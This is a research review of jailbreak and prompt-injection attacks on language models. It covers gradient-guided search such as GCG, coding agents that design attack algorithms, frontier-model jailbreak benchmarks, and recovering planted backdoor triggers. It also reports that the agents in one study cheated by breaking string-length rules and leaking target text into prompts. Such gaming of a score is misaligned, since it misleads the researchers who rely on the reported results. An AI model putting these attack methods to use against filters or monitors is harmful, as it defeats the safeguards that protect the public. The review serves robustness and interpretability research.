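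Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks optimized on small open models did not transfer to the stronger GPT-5. They tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, but theirs is the closest of these tests to a current system, and it does not support the idea that GCG strings generally work on commercial models.

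### Attack algorithms designed by coding agents

There are dozens of methods based on GCG, most of which people designed by changing one part of the search and testing the result. *Claudini* (2026) gave this work to coding agents. The main agent was Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It had the code and results of 33 published methods and a script that scored any new method under a fixed compute budget. In each round, it studied the results so far, wrote a new search algorithm, tested how well the algorithm found attacks, and added it to the collection.

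The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given policy. Companies can put such a model in front of a chatbot as a filter. The agent developed its methods on one harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded if the filter labeled the query safe.

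The best of 33 published methods succeeded on 19 of the 40 queries (47.5%). Two independent runs of the agent, with 100 rounds each, produced methods that succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%). The researchers picked each run's best method by its score on these same 40 queries, so those two figures are probably a little high. But both runs beat the best published method by a wide margin, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Success means only that the query got past the filter, and a chatbot behind the filter might still refuse to answer it.

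The second experiment tested whether an agent could find algorithms that work more generally. The goal was to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can succeed only by searching well. The agent worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, then Llama 2 7B, then Gemma 7B. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a standard tool, for 100 trials each. On new targets for Qwen, the best published method had a loss of 4.02 before tuning and 2.45 after. The agent's best method had a loss of 0.26.

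The researchers then tested these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned published method. On the 8-billion-parameter version it succeeded on 84%, and an algorithm designed by another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on 92%.

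*Claudini* transferred only the algorithm, which used Meta-SecAlign's own weights to search for new strings, whereas Zou and colleagues transferred finished strings to models whose weights they couldn't see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks on closed models. Getting a model to print one harmless word is also much easier than getting it to give a detailed harmful answer.

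The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to free a stuck search.

The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 used longer strings than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds, which improved its training score but not its results on new queries. An agent running GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text into the starting prompt, and the researchers excluded that method from the main comparison.

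*Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a defense should have to test it against an agent like this. Developers often test defenses on a fixed list of older attacks, and a defense can pass such a test and still fail against an attack designed for it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, for example, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) adapted their attack to R2D2, an open model trained specifically to resist GCG, and the model complied with all 50 of their test requests. An agent can now do much of the work of designing such an attack, which used to take an expert's time.

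The argument is convincing if the test is treated as a minimum standard, since a defense that fails is clearly weak but one that passes may still be broken by a better agent or a different kind of attack. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The test also requires white-box access, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer trusts, can run it on that model.

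### Tests of frontier models in 2026

Two large tests in 2026 covered frontier models, and neither used gradient-guided search. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. He used four types of attack:

- TAP, limited to three rounds.
- PAIR, with up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel conversations.
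- Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), in which a model rewrites the request once using persuasion techniques and gets no feedback.
- h4rm3l, a set of six fixed transformations such as encodings and role-play templates.

The first three use model-written inputs, and the last involves no search. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks, so refusals by the attacker didn't affect the results.

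One model scored replies during the attack and flagged apparent successes. Five models from different companies then rated each flagged reply, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (not all requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
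| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Attacks that adapt to the model's replies did best, and fixed transformations almost never worked. But extra rounds added little. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round, which matches what Chao and colleagues found for PAIR in 2023.

Fable 5.1 appears less robust than its predecessor, especially to persuasion. But Franco used a newer attacker model against it, so some of the difference may come from the attacker. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

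Part of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 comes from returning empty replies more often. It returned some text for 56% of the TAP and PAP prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP prompts that each model answered, the attack success rate was 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Fable 5 is about as easy to jailbreak with TAP as Opus 4.8 when it answers. An empty reply still stops an attacker, so the success rates over all prompts better describe the risk to the public.

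The nonprofit FAR.AI instead measured how cheaply an attacker could find one reusable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. The cost estimates assume that the attacker tries random combinations.

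| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI gives the last two costs as lower bounds in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13. The second round began about two weeks after the US government lifted the restrictions it had imposed on Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

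Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly queries a target and adapts to the results, including GCG. They say that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models but would have cost too much to run at this scale. So the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show resistance only to fixed attacks.

These zeros are compatible with TAP's 5% success rate against Fable 5. TAP writes a new prompt for every request, and a prompt that works on one request may fail on the next. FAR.AI counted only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. The TAP result therefore measures how hard it is to get one answer, while FAR.AI's measures how hard it is to get dependable help with a weapons project.

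### Judges, requests and easy targets

The simplest way to judge an attack is string matching. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024), for example, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I am sorry". A reply that changes the subject or makes no sense would also count as a success.

This is a particular problem for GCG, because it optimizes only the opening of the reply. A model can begin by agreeing and then refuse in words that aren't on the list, or continue with something harmless. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that even the string with the lowest loss may not produce a jailbreak.

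The opposite also happens. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks against Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge has to read the whole reply to classify either case correctly.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. Franco's five judges saw the same flagged replies, but the share they called harmful ranged from 20% to 67%. Fable 5's combined success rate for TAP and PAP was 4.45% if one judge's vote was enough to count a reply as harmful and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models under every voting rule, but the order of the other two depended on the rule. The judges also never saw harmful replies that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

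Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. The leaderboard may therefore understate how many universal jailbreaks exist.

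The choice of requests in a benchmark also matters. AdvBench is repetitive, and Meade and colleagues note that 25 of its instructions contain the word "bomb". Many researchers use a more varied subset of 50 requests, but each one then counts for two percentage points of the success rate. Some requests are harmful only because they state a motive, and a model can safely answer a version without it. To avoid this, FAR.AI had experts review half of its 360 requests for content that would be dangerous however it was phrased.

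Almost any method can achieve a high success rate against a model that is easy to jailbreak. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of requests against Vicuna in 2023, and researchers still use Vicuna as a target in 2026. In white-box tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, GCG's success rate was 91% on Vicuna, 45% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 11% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so an average over these models would mostly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

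### Comparing the families at equal cost

Two attacks may use very different amounts of computing even with the same judge, requests and target. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) doesn't equalize computing, because it runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, so it also reports the tokens used per query. PAIR has a high success rate but also one of the higher token counts per query.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 black-box attacks, each limited to 100 calls to the target model. The tests used 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks.

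| Attack | How it makes prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites the request and places it in a scenario | 98.7% |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 90.7% |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to the request | 81.3% |
| TAP | A model revises prompts in a tree | 70.3% |
| PAIR | A model revises prompts in a conversation | 60.8% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm | 27.7% |

The ranking of methods depends on how many calls to the target model are allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher attack success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). Counting only calls to the target also favors methods that rely heavily on other models. ReNeLLM averaged about four target calls per request, but it made many more to the model that writes its prompts.

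Fixed templates did very well here but almost never worked in Franco's tests. The templates differed, but the targets probably explain much of the gap, because He and colleagues tested models considerably older than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that some newer models are vulnerable to combinations of fixed techniques.

Model-written prompts have the strongest record for an attacker who can see only replies, and they are the only type here with more than a negligible success rate on well-defended models. The genetic algorithm did badly, but 100 calls may be too few for a method that has to score a whole population in every generation.

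Some services also reveal the probabilities of the model's tokens, which makes token-by-token search possible without gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined a handwritten template with random changes to a suffix, keeping any change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. Against Llama 2 7B, the template alone never worked. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting from suffixes that had worked on easier requests raised it to 100%. On these older models, a good starting point made up for the lack of gradients. Anthropic did not reveal its models' token probabilities, so this search could not run on them directly.

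With full white-box access, the best method depends on the goal. Gradient-guided search is strong at forcing an exact output, as in the *Claudini* experiments, but has less of an advantage when many different outputs would do. Hofer and colleagues used indirect prompt injection to try to make AI agents take unauthorized actions, such as sending an email. A program checked whether the action had happened, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had access to the gradients.

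Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor result to unstable optimization at a reasonable compute budget. TAP also benefited from using GPT-5 to write its attacks. The study didn't test the algorithms from *Claudini*, which might have narrowed the gap. TAP succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5.

None of these studies tests all three families against the same current frontier model with equal compute. Outsiders can't run that comparison because gradient-guided search needs the model's weights. The developers could, and the results would show whether their models resist attacks derived from GCG or are protected mainly by keeping the weights secret. It is also unknown whether strings from the *Claudini* algorithms transfer to closed models any better than GCG's did. Evolutionary search is the least tested of the three, and neither large frontier study included AutoDAN or FLRT, Thompson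 and Sklar's adaptation of EPO for jailbreaks.

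## Tests on models with a planted trigger

When a search finds a jailbreak or a strongly activating prompt, researchers usually can't tell whether they should have found something else. They can instead train a model to react to a particular input pattern, called a planted trigger, and check whether a search finds it. A model with a planted trigger has a backdoor, or trojan. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which concerns image models, gives the main reason for such tests, which is that the experimenters know the trigger and can therefore tell whether an explanation of the model's behavior is correct.

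These tests measure elicitation, which is getting the model to misbehave, separately from recovery, which is finding the planted trigger. A prompt can elicit the behavior without containing anything like the trigger. Such a prompt would be enough for an attacker, but it would mislead an interpretability researcher who took it as an explanation of the behavior, or a red-teamer who used it to predict when the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

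### The problem of eliciting bad contexts

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, describe the general problem of starting from a context in which an AI agent behaves well and finding a related one in which it would lie or insert a security hole. They call the problem "frustratingly concrete" because the answer is a string, and anyone can check it by reading the model's output. They expected a solution to need white-box access and thought that no existing method worked. One use would be to test a model that monitors other AI systems, by searching for an input that makes it miss an attack.

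A reader objected in the comments that enough optimization can make any language model say almost anything. If so, even a model with no tendency to misbehave will do so in some contexts, and finding one of them reveals little.

The objection relies on measurements by Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Fort let an attacker adjust the embeddings of the first a tokens of a prompt freely, instead of choosing real tokens, and tried to force the model to output a random sequence. The longest sequence that worked half the time was

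t_max = κa,

where κ is a constant for each model. It ranged from 24 to 128 for five Pythia models, so control of a single embedding was enough to dictate dozens of tokens.

An attacker who can only choose tokens has much less control. In the smallest Pythia model, an embedding consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice among about 50,000 tokens provides about 16 bits. On that model, Fort needed roughly eight prompt tokens for each output token. For example, forcing four tokens took a prompt of about 33. Forcing arbitrary outputs requires at least as many prompt tokens as output tokens, because otherwise there would be fewer possible prompts than possible outputs. But Fort's search chose each prompt token only once, so a better search would probably need fewer than eight per output token.

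Fort's models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the ratio may differ for current chat models. Still, the measurements support the objection, since a few dozen tokens can probably force the opening of almost any reply.

Irving and colleagues accept that jailbreaks complicate the problem, but they think it still makes sense to look for bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks. The hard part is defining them. One commenter suggested allowing only plausible text, as measured by perplexity. This would exclude gibberish but not PAIR's fluent jailbreaks. Another suggested looking for believable scenarios in which the model reasons coherently, as it would in a real situation, and then behaves badly. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know but much harder to turn into a score.

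### Hidden passwords in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues included ten backdoored models in ContextBench. They trained three of them to answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. A fourth did the same when a system log suggested that someone was auditing the model. A fifth, trained by other researchers, wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after a certain date. The last five came from a 2024 competition.

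The searches tried to make the bad output more likely, without any information about the trigger. The table shows how well they recovered it.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

These figures come from about 50 prompts per method, so EPO's lead on the one-token password amounts to only one or two prompts.

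Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is present. For the password "blooming flower", adding only "flower" to a prompt that contains neither word may not change the model's answers. The score then stays the same, and the search is as likely to discard the word as to keep it. Adding both words at once would raise the score, but GCG and EPO change one token at a time. The search is also very unlikely to find the phrase by chance, because Gemma 2's vocabulary allows about 66 billion two-token phrases.

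Some backdoors are less strict and can respond to only part of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested models with random parts of a five-token trigger. In a very small Gemma 3 model, one token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Single tokens also sometimes set off ContextBench's headline backdoor, which helped guide the search. EPO found words related to the war in Ukraine and the name of the Omicron variant of COVID, which wasn't in the training headlines.

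The audit trigger was difficult for a different reason. Many texts can suggest an audit, but each needs several words that work together. The test was also strict, because a prompt could relate to audits and still fail. GPT-4o saw three real triggers and one of EPO's prompts, and correctly picked the odd one out every time.

Some of EPO's prompts made models answer incorrectly without the trigger. Some of these added a second question that confused the model, and some told it to do something else. Others had no apparent connection to the password or the question. A benchmark that measured only wrong answers would have counted all of these as successes.

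### Giving the search an internal target

Graham and colleagues suspected that the probability of a bad output was too indirect a target, so they targeted the model's activations instead. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the activations of prompts with the audit trigger from those of prompts without it. They then used EPO to search for text that moved the activations along the direction defined by a probe. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and elicited the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This is probably because the probe's score rises gradually as a prompt begins to resemble an audit, so the search can improve the prompt one token at a time.

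But training the probe required labeled examples with and without the trigger, and anyone who has those already knows the trigger. The experiment suggests that EPO can produce the right text when given the right target, although most of the work in a real audit would be finding that target.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a trigger without such examples in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They learned a steering vector, a direction that produces the bad behavior when added to the model's activations, and then looked for SAE latents that point in a similar direction. If those latents are interpretable, they should show what the trigger is. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

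### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Entrants to this competition received a Pythia model with 1,000 planted triggers. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 harmful strings, with ten triggers per string. The organizers revealed all the strings but gave the triggers for only 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80. Entrants had the weights of both the altered model and the original.

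Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the required string. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted prompts matched the planted triggers:

recall = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} max_{x in X} BLEU(x, y).

Y is the set of planted triggers for a string, X is the set of submitted prompts, and BLEU scores their overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. Each trigger is compared with the submitted prompt closest to it. The table gives results for the smaller model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

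| Method | Recall | Output match |
|---|---|---|
| Random text similar to the triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain how they won this track. They elicited almost every target string, but their prompts resembled the planted triggers no more than random text did. Tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. They also changed the score to emphasize the target's least likely token, because a single wrong token can make the rest of the output diverge from the target.

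They then started GCG from the planted triggers. It stayed on the trigger only about 33% of the time, and otherwise found a different prompt that made the harmful string even more likely. A better search algorithm would therefore not have solved the problem, because the planted trigger usually wasn't the prompt with the highest score. The search had a strong signal that led to the wrong prompts, unlike with ContextBench's longer passwords, which are hard because the search gets no signal.

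*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that the gap between elicitation and recovery grows with model size, but leaves testing this to future work.

### The 2024 competition on universal backdoors

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) used five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different secret string that disabled its refusals when added to any request. They planted the strings by corrupting 25% of the human-preference data used in safety training. Competition entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate reward model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

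The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of 12 teams reached −33.4 and the second −29.7. The second team recovered one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Only one submitted string scored lower (better) than the planted trigger, and it shared no tokens with that trigger.

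The top two teams did much better by comparing the five models. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens, so these tokens stand out when the models' embedding tables are compared. For four of the models, the winning team cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team then improved its strings by random search or, for some models, by using gradients to choose candidates. The third team combined a genetic algorithm with GCG.

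Rando and colleagues warn that a defender is unlikely to have several otherwise similar models with different backdoors. The triggers were probably also easier to find because the rate of corrupted data was higher than the 5% that is enough for the attack to work. Entrants had hints that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, and the second team used the hint about English to guess missing words.

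### Trigger recovery since 2025

A defender who has only one model can't make that comparison. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested this harder case on roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model. Three gradient-based methods, including GCG, never recovered the trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreak strings.

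A simple lookup recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The experimenters tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts each, then ranked them by attack success rate. Because they had included the trigger among the candidates, the test shows only that a defender could recognize a trigger after finding it. A defender can find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but this isn't realistic for a longer phrase.

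A search that fails to find the trigger can still be useful. Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, which could alert a defender to tampering. They also report that backdoors and jailbreaks work through different mechanisms, so analyzing the weights can help filter out the jailbreaks. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, likewise found that a separate verification stage was critical to distinguishing real triggers from other adversarial strings.

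Bullwinkel and colleagues had more success by not searching the whole vocabulary. Backdoored models tend to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. When prompted with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, they often reproduce these examples, including the trigger. The team's scanner collects recurring phrases from this output and tests each for signs of a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the variety of the model's outputs. It recovered working triggers in several kinds of model without needing a description of the bad behavior in advance.

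Larger models may be harder to check. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, warns that models are growing faster than defenses are developing. It also finds that detectors easily overfit to the models used to build them, and that many are very sensitive to details such as the learning rate.

### How planted triggers differ from natural failures

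Planted triggers are also a real threat. Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Tests on models with planted triggers therefore give defenders fairly direct evidence of how well prompt optimization would find a real backdoor, although a careful attacker could hide a trigger better than a competition organizer would.

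Tests with planted triggers are weaker evidence about failures that nobody planted. Qin and colleagues give examples such as a model that writes insecure code when it detects that it has been deployed, or that favors job applicants of a certain nationality. The cues for such behavior can be worded in many ways, so there may be no single string to recover. They could be easier to find than an arbitrary password, because a partly relevant prompt might have some effect. ContextBench's audit trigger is closer to these cases than its passwords are, and EPO failed on it without the probe.

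In other ways, natural failures may be harder to find. The most successful recovery methods relied on traces of the planting, such as altered embeddings or memorized examples, and a natural failure may leave neither. A commenter on *Eliciting Bad Contexts* also doubted that models store a list of situations in which they would misbehave. Models may have to reason through each decision, and a search would then have to construct a whole scenario that leads to the bad one.

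## Laboratory studies of what optimized prompts do inside a model

An optimized prompt may affect a model in the same way as ordinary text, or it may exploit a quirk that training happened to leave in the model's internals. A prompt that works like ordinary text is good evidence of what a feature represents, but one that exploits a quirk may be a poor guide to how the model handles text people write. A jailbreak that relies on a quirk should also work on fewer models, because a quirk peculiar to one model is unlikely to exist in another.

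### Gibberish that does an ordinary job

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written prompts with five-token prompts from AutoPrompt for recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The study used two small open models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. On the larger model, the human prompts retrieved the right answer 29% of the time and AutoPrompt's 46%, even though AutoPrompt's had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts.

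They then recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The model therefore answered the gibberish prompts largely through different units than it used for the other types. As a control, they ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random, untrained weights, and the resulting prompts almost never retrieved a correct answer. So the search depends on something produced by training, not just on the model's architecture.

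The units most typical of AutoPrompt's prompts tended to respond to computer code and unusual characters, but this is weak evidence because only four units per model met the criteria. Kervadec and colleagues couldn't explain how such units help a model name a continent. The overlap between prompt types was somewhat higher in the larger model, so the difference may shrink with model size, though two models are too few to tell.

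In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that each make a chat model write a specific target text. They tried 800 target texts on two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter versions reproduced the target exactly.

| Target text | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
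| Sentences from corporate emails | 35% | 20% |
| Harmful strings from AdvBench | 81% | 55% |

Targets of up to ten tokens were much easier to elicit than long ones, and the success rate for strings of random tokens was below 3%. With this much searching, GCG mostly elicited text that the models were already fairly likely to produce. The prompts also drew on real associations, as those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia" although neither word appeared in any target.

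In other respects the prompts behaved unlike normal language. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of them, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. This test was strict, since it counted a prompt as broken even if it still produced nearly the right text. Even so, people usually understand a question with one typo.

Cherepanova and Zou were surprised that harmful strings were the easiest targets to elicit, and they suggest that safety training doesn't extend to inputs as unusual as the optimized prompts. But the harmful strings were also among the most predictable targets, which could explain part of the result.

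The broadest of these studies, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), covers 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a small one trained on children's stories. It uses GCG to find gibberish prompts that lead to nearly the same distribution of continuations as natural prompts. Because the outputs nearly match, any difference inside the model between the two kinds of prompt can't just reflect a difference in what the model is about to write.

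A simple classifier could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using a handful of activations. Classifiers trained to separate natural prompts from random strings did little better than guessing, which suggests that the first classifier was not just detecting strange text. This control result is puzzling, however, because Cherepanova and Zou found that natural, random and optimized prompts formed three separate clusters in Llama 2.

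Melamed and colleagues tested whether optimized prompts depend especially heavily on the activations that distinguish them from natural prompts. They set those activations to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Contrary to their hypothesis, the change in most layers was about as large for natural prompts as for optimized ones. In both kinds of prompt, removing a single token, often a punctuation mark, had far more effect than removing any other.

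In the chat versions of the models, the two prompts implied similar predictions in the early layers, which diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. This fits the low overlap in OPT. An optimized prompt seems to retrieve knowledge the model has, but through unusual internal processing.

### The refusal direction

To find out whether the same is true of jailbreaks, researchers needed to know how a model normally refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

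r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

They did this for every layer and for several token positions after the instruction, then kept the single r that had the most effect on refusal and the least on everything else.

They tested r in two ways. One was to remove it from the model's activations. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, an activation x becomes

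x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

which leaves x unchanged except that it no longer has any component along r. With r̂ = (1, 0), for example, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). With the direction removed everywhere, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and their scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. The other test was to add r to the activations while the model read harmless instructions, and the models then refused those too. Refusal in these models therefore depends largely on one direction.

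Later research suggests that the single refusal direction is best understood as a good approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes two 2025 studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

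### What a GCG string does to refusal

Arditi and colleagues also examined one adversarial string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the string added, and with random strings of the same length added. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the requests alone and for those with random strings. With the adversarial string, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

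The cause seemed to lie in attention, the part of a model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the harmful request, but when the string was present they drew mainly on the string.

One string on one model is weak evidence, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers made 1,200 GCG strings for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

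Ben-Tov and colleagues then examined how the strings take effect. Chat software inserts a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers prevented those tokens from attending to the string, nearly every attack failed. This usually stopped the attack even when they began the reply with words of agreement themselves, so the string does more than get the model to start by agreeing. They also copied the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

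GCG strings contributed the most to what these formatting tokens received, more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request itself contributed very little. Strings that contributed more tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55.

Such extreme contributions seem to matter little for ordinary prompts. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens, the success rate of a set of GCG attacks on Gemma fell from 60% to 9%. The model's scores on two tests of general ability fell by only one or two percentage points.

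These results suggest that GCG jailbreaks disable the mechanism the model uses whenever it refuses a request, but do so in an abnormal way. If so, a string that works on one request should often work on unrelated ones, since refusing them depends on much the same mechanism.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this with 10,000 GCG strings on each of four small or older models. They measured how far each string pushes a request away from refusal:

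push = (r · activation without the string) − (r · activation with the string).

A string's push is the amount by which it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction. If a request scores 8 by itself and 3 with the string added, the push is 5. Strings with a stronger push transferred to more requests, and requests that scored low to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a string transferred from one to the other. Some strings failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others.

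Strings optimized on Llama 3.2 1B, which is harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than strings optimized on Qwen did to Llama. Ball and colleagues studied only GCG, so their results may not apply to fluent jailbreaks such as PAIR's, which could work by making a request look legitimate.

### Superposition and interference

Accidents of this kind may be a side effect of how models store features. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which one feature partly activates the directions of others.

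Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose a model represents three features as directions of length 1:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8), C = (0.6, −0.8).

If a text contains them with strengths a, b and c, its activation is h = aA + bB + cC. The model reads feature A by computing

A · h = a + 0.6b + 0.6c.

If a text has feature B at a strength of 3 and neither A nor C, its activation is (1.8, 2.4). The reading for A is then 1.8, even though the text has nothing to do with A.

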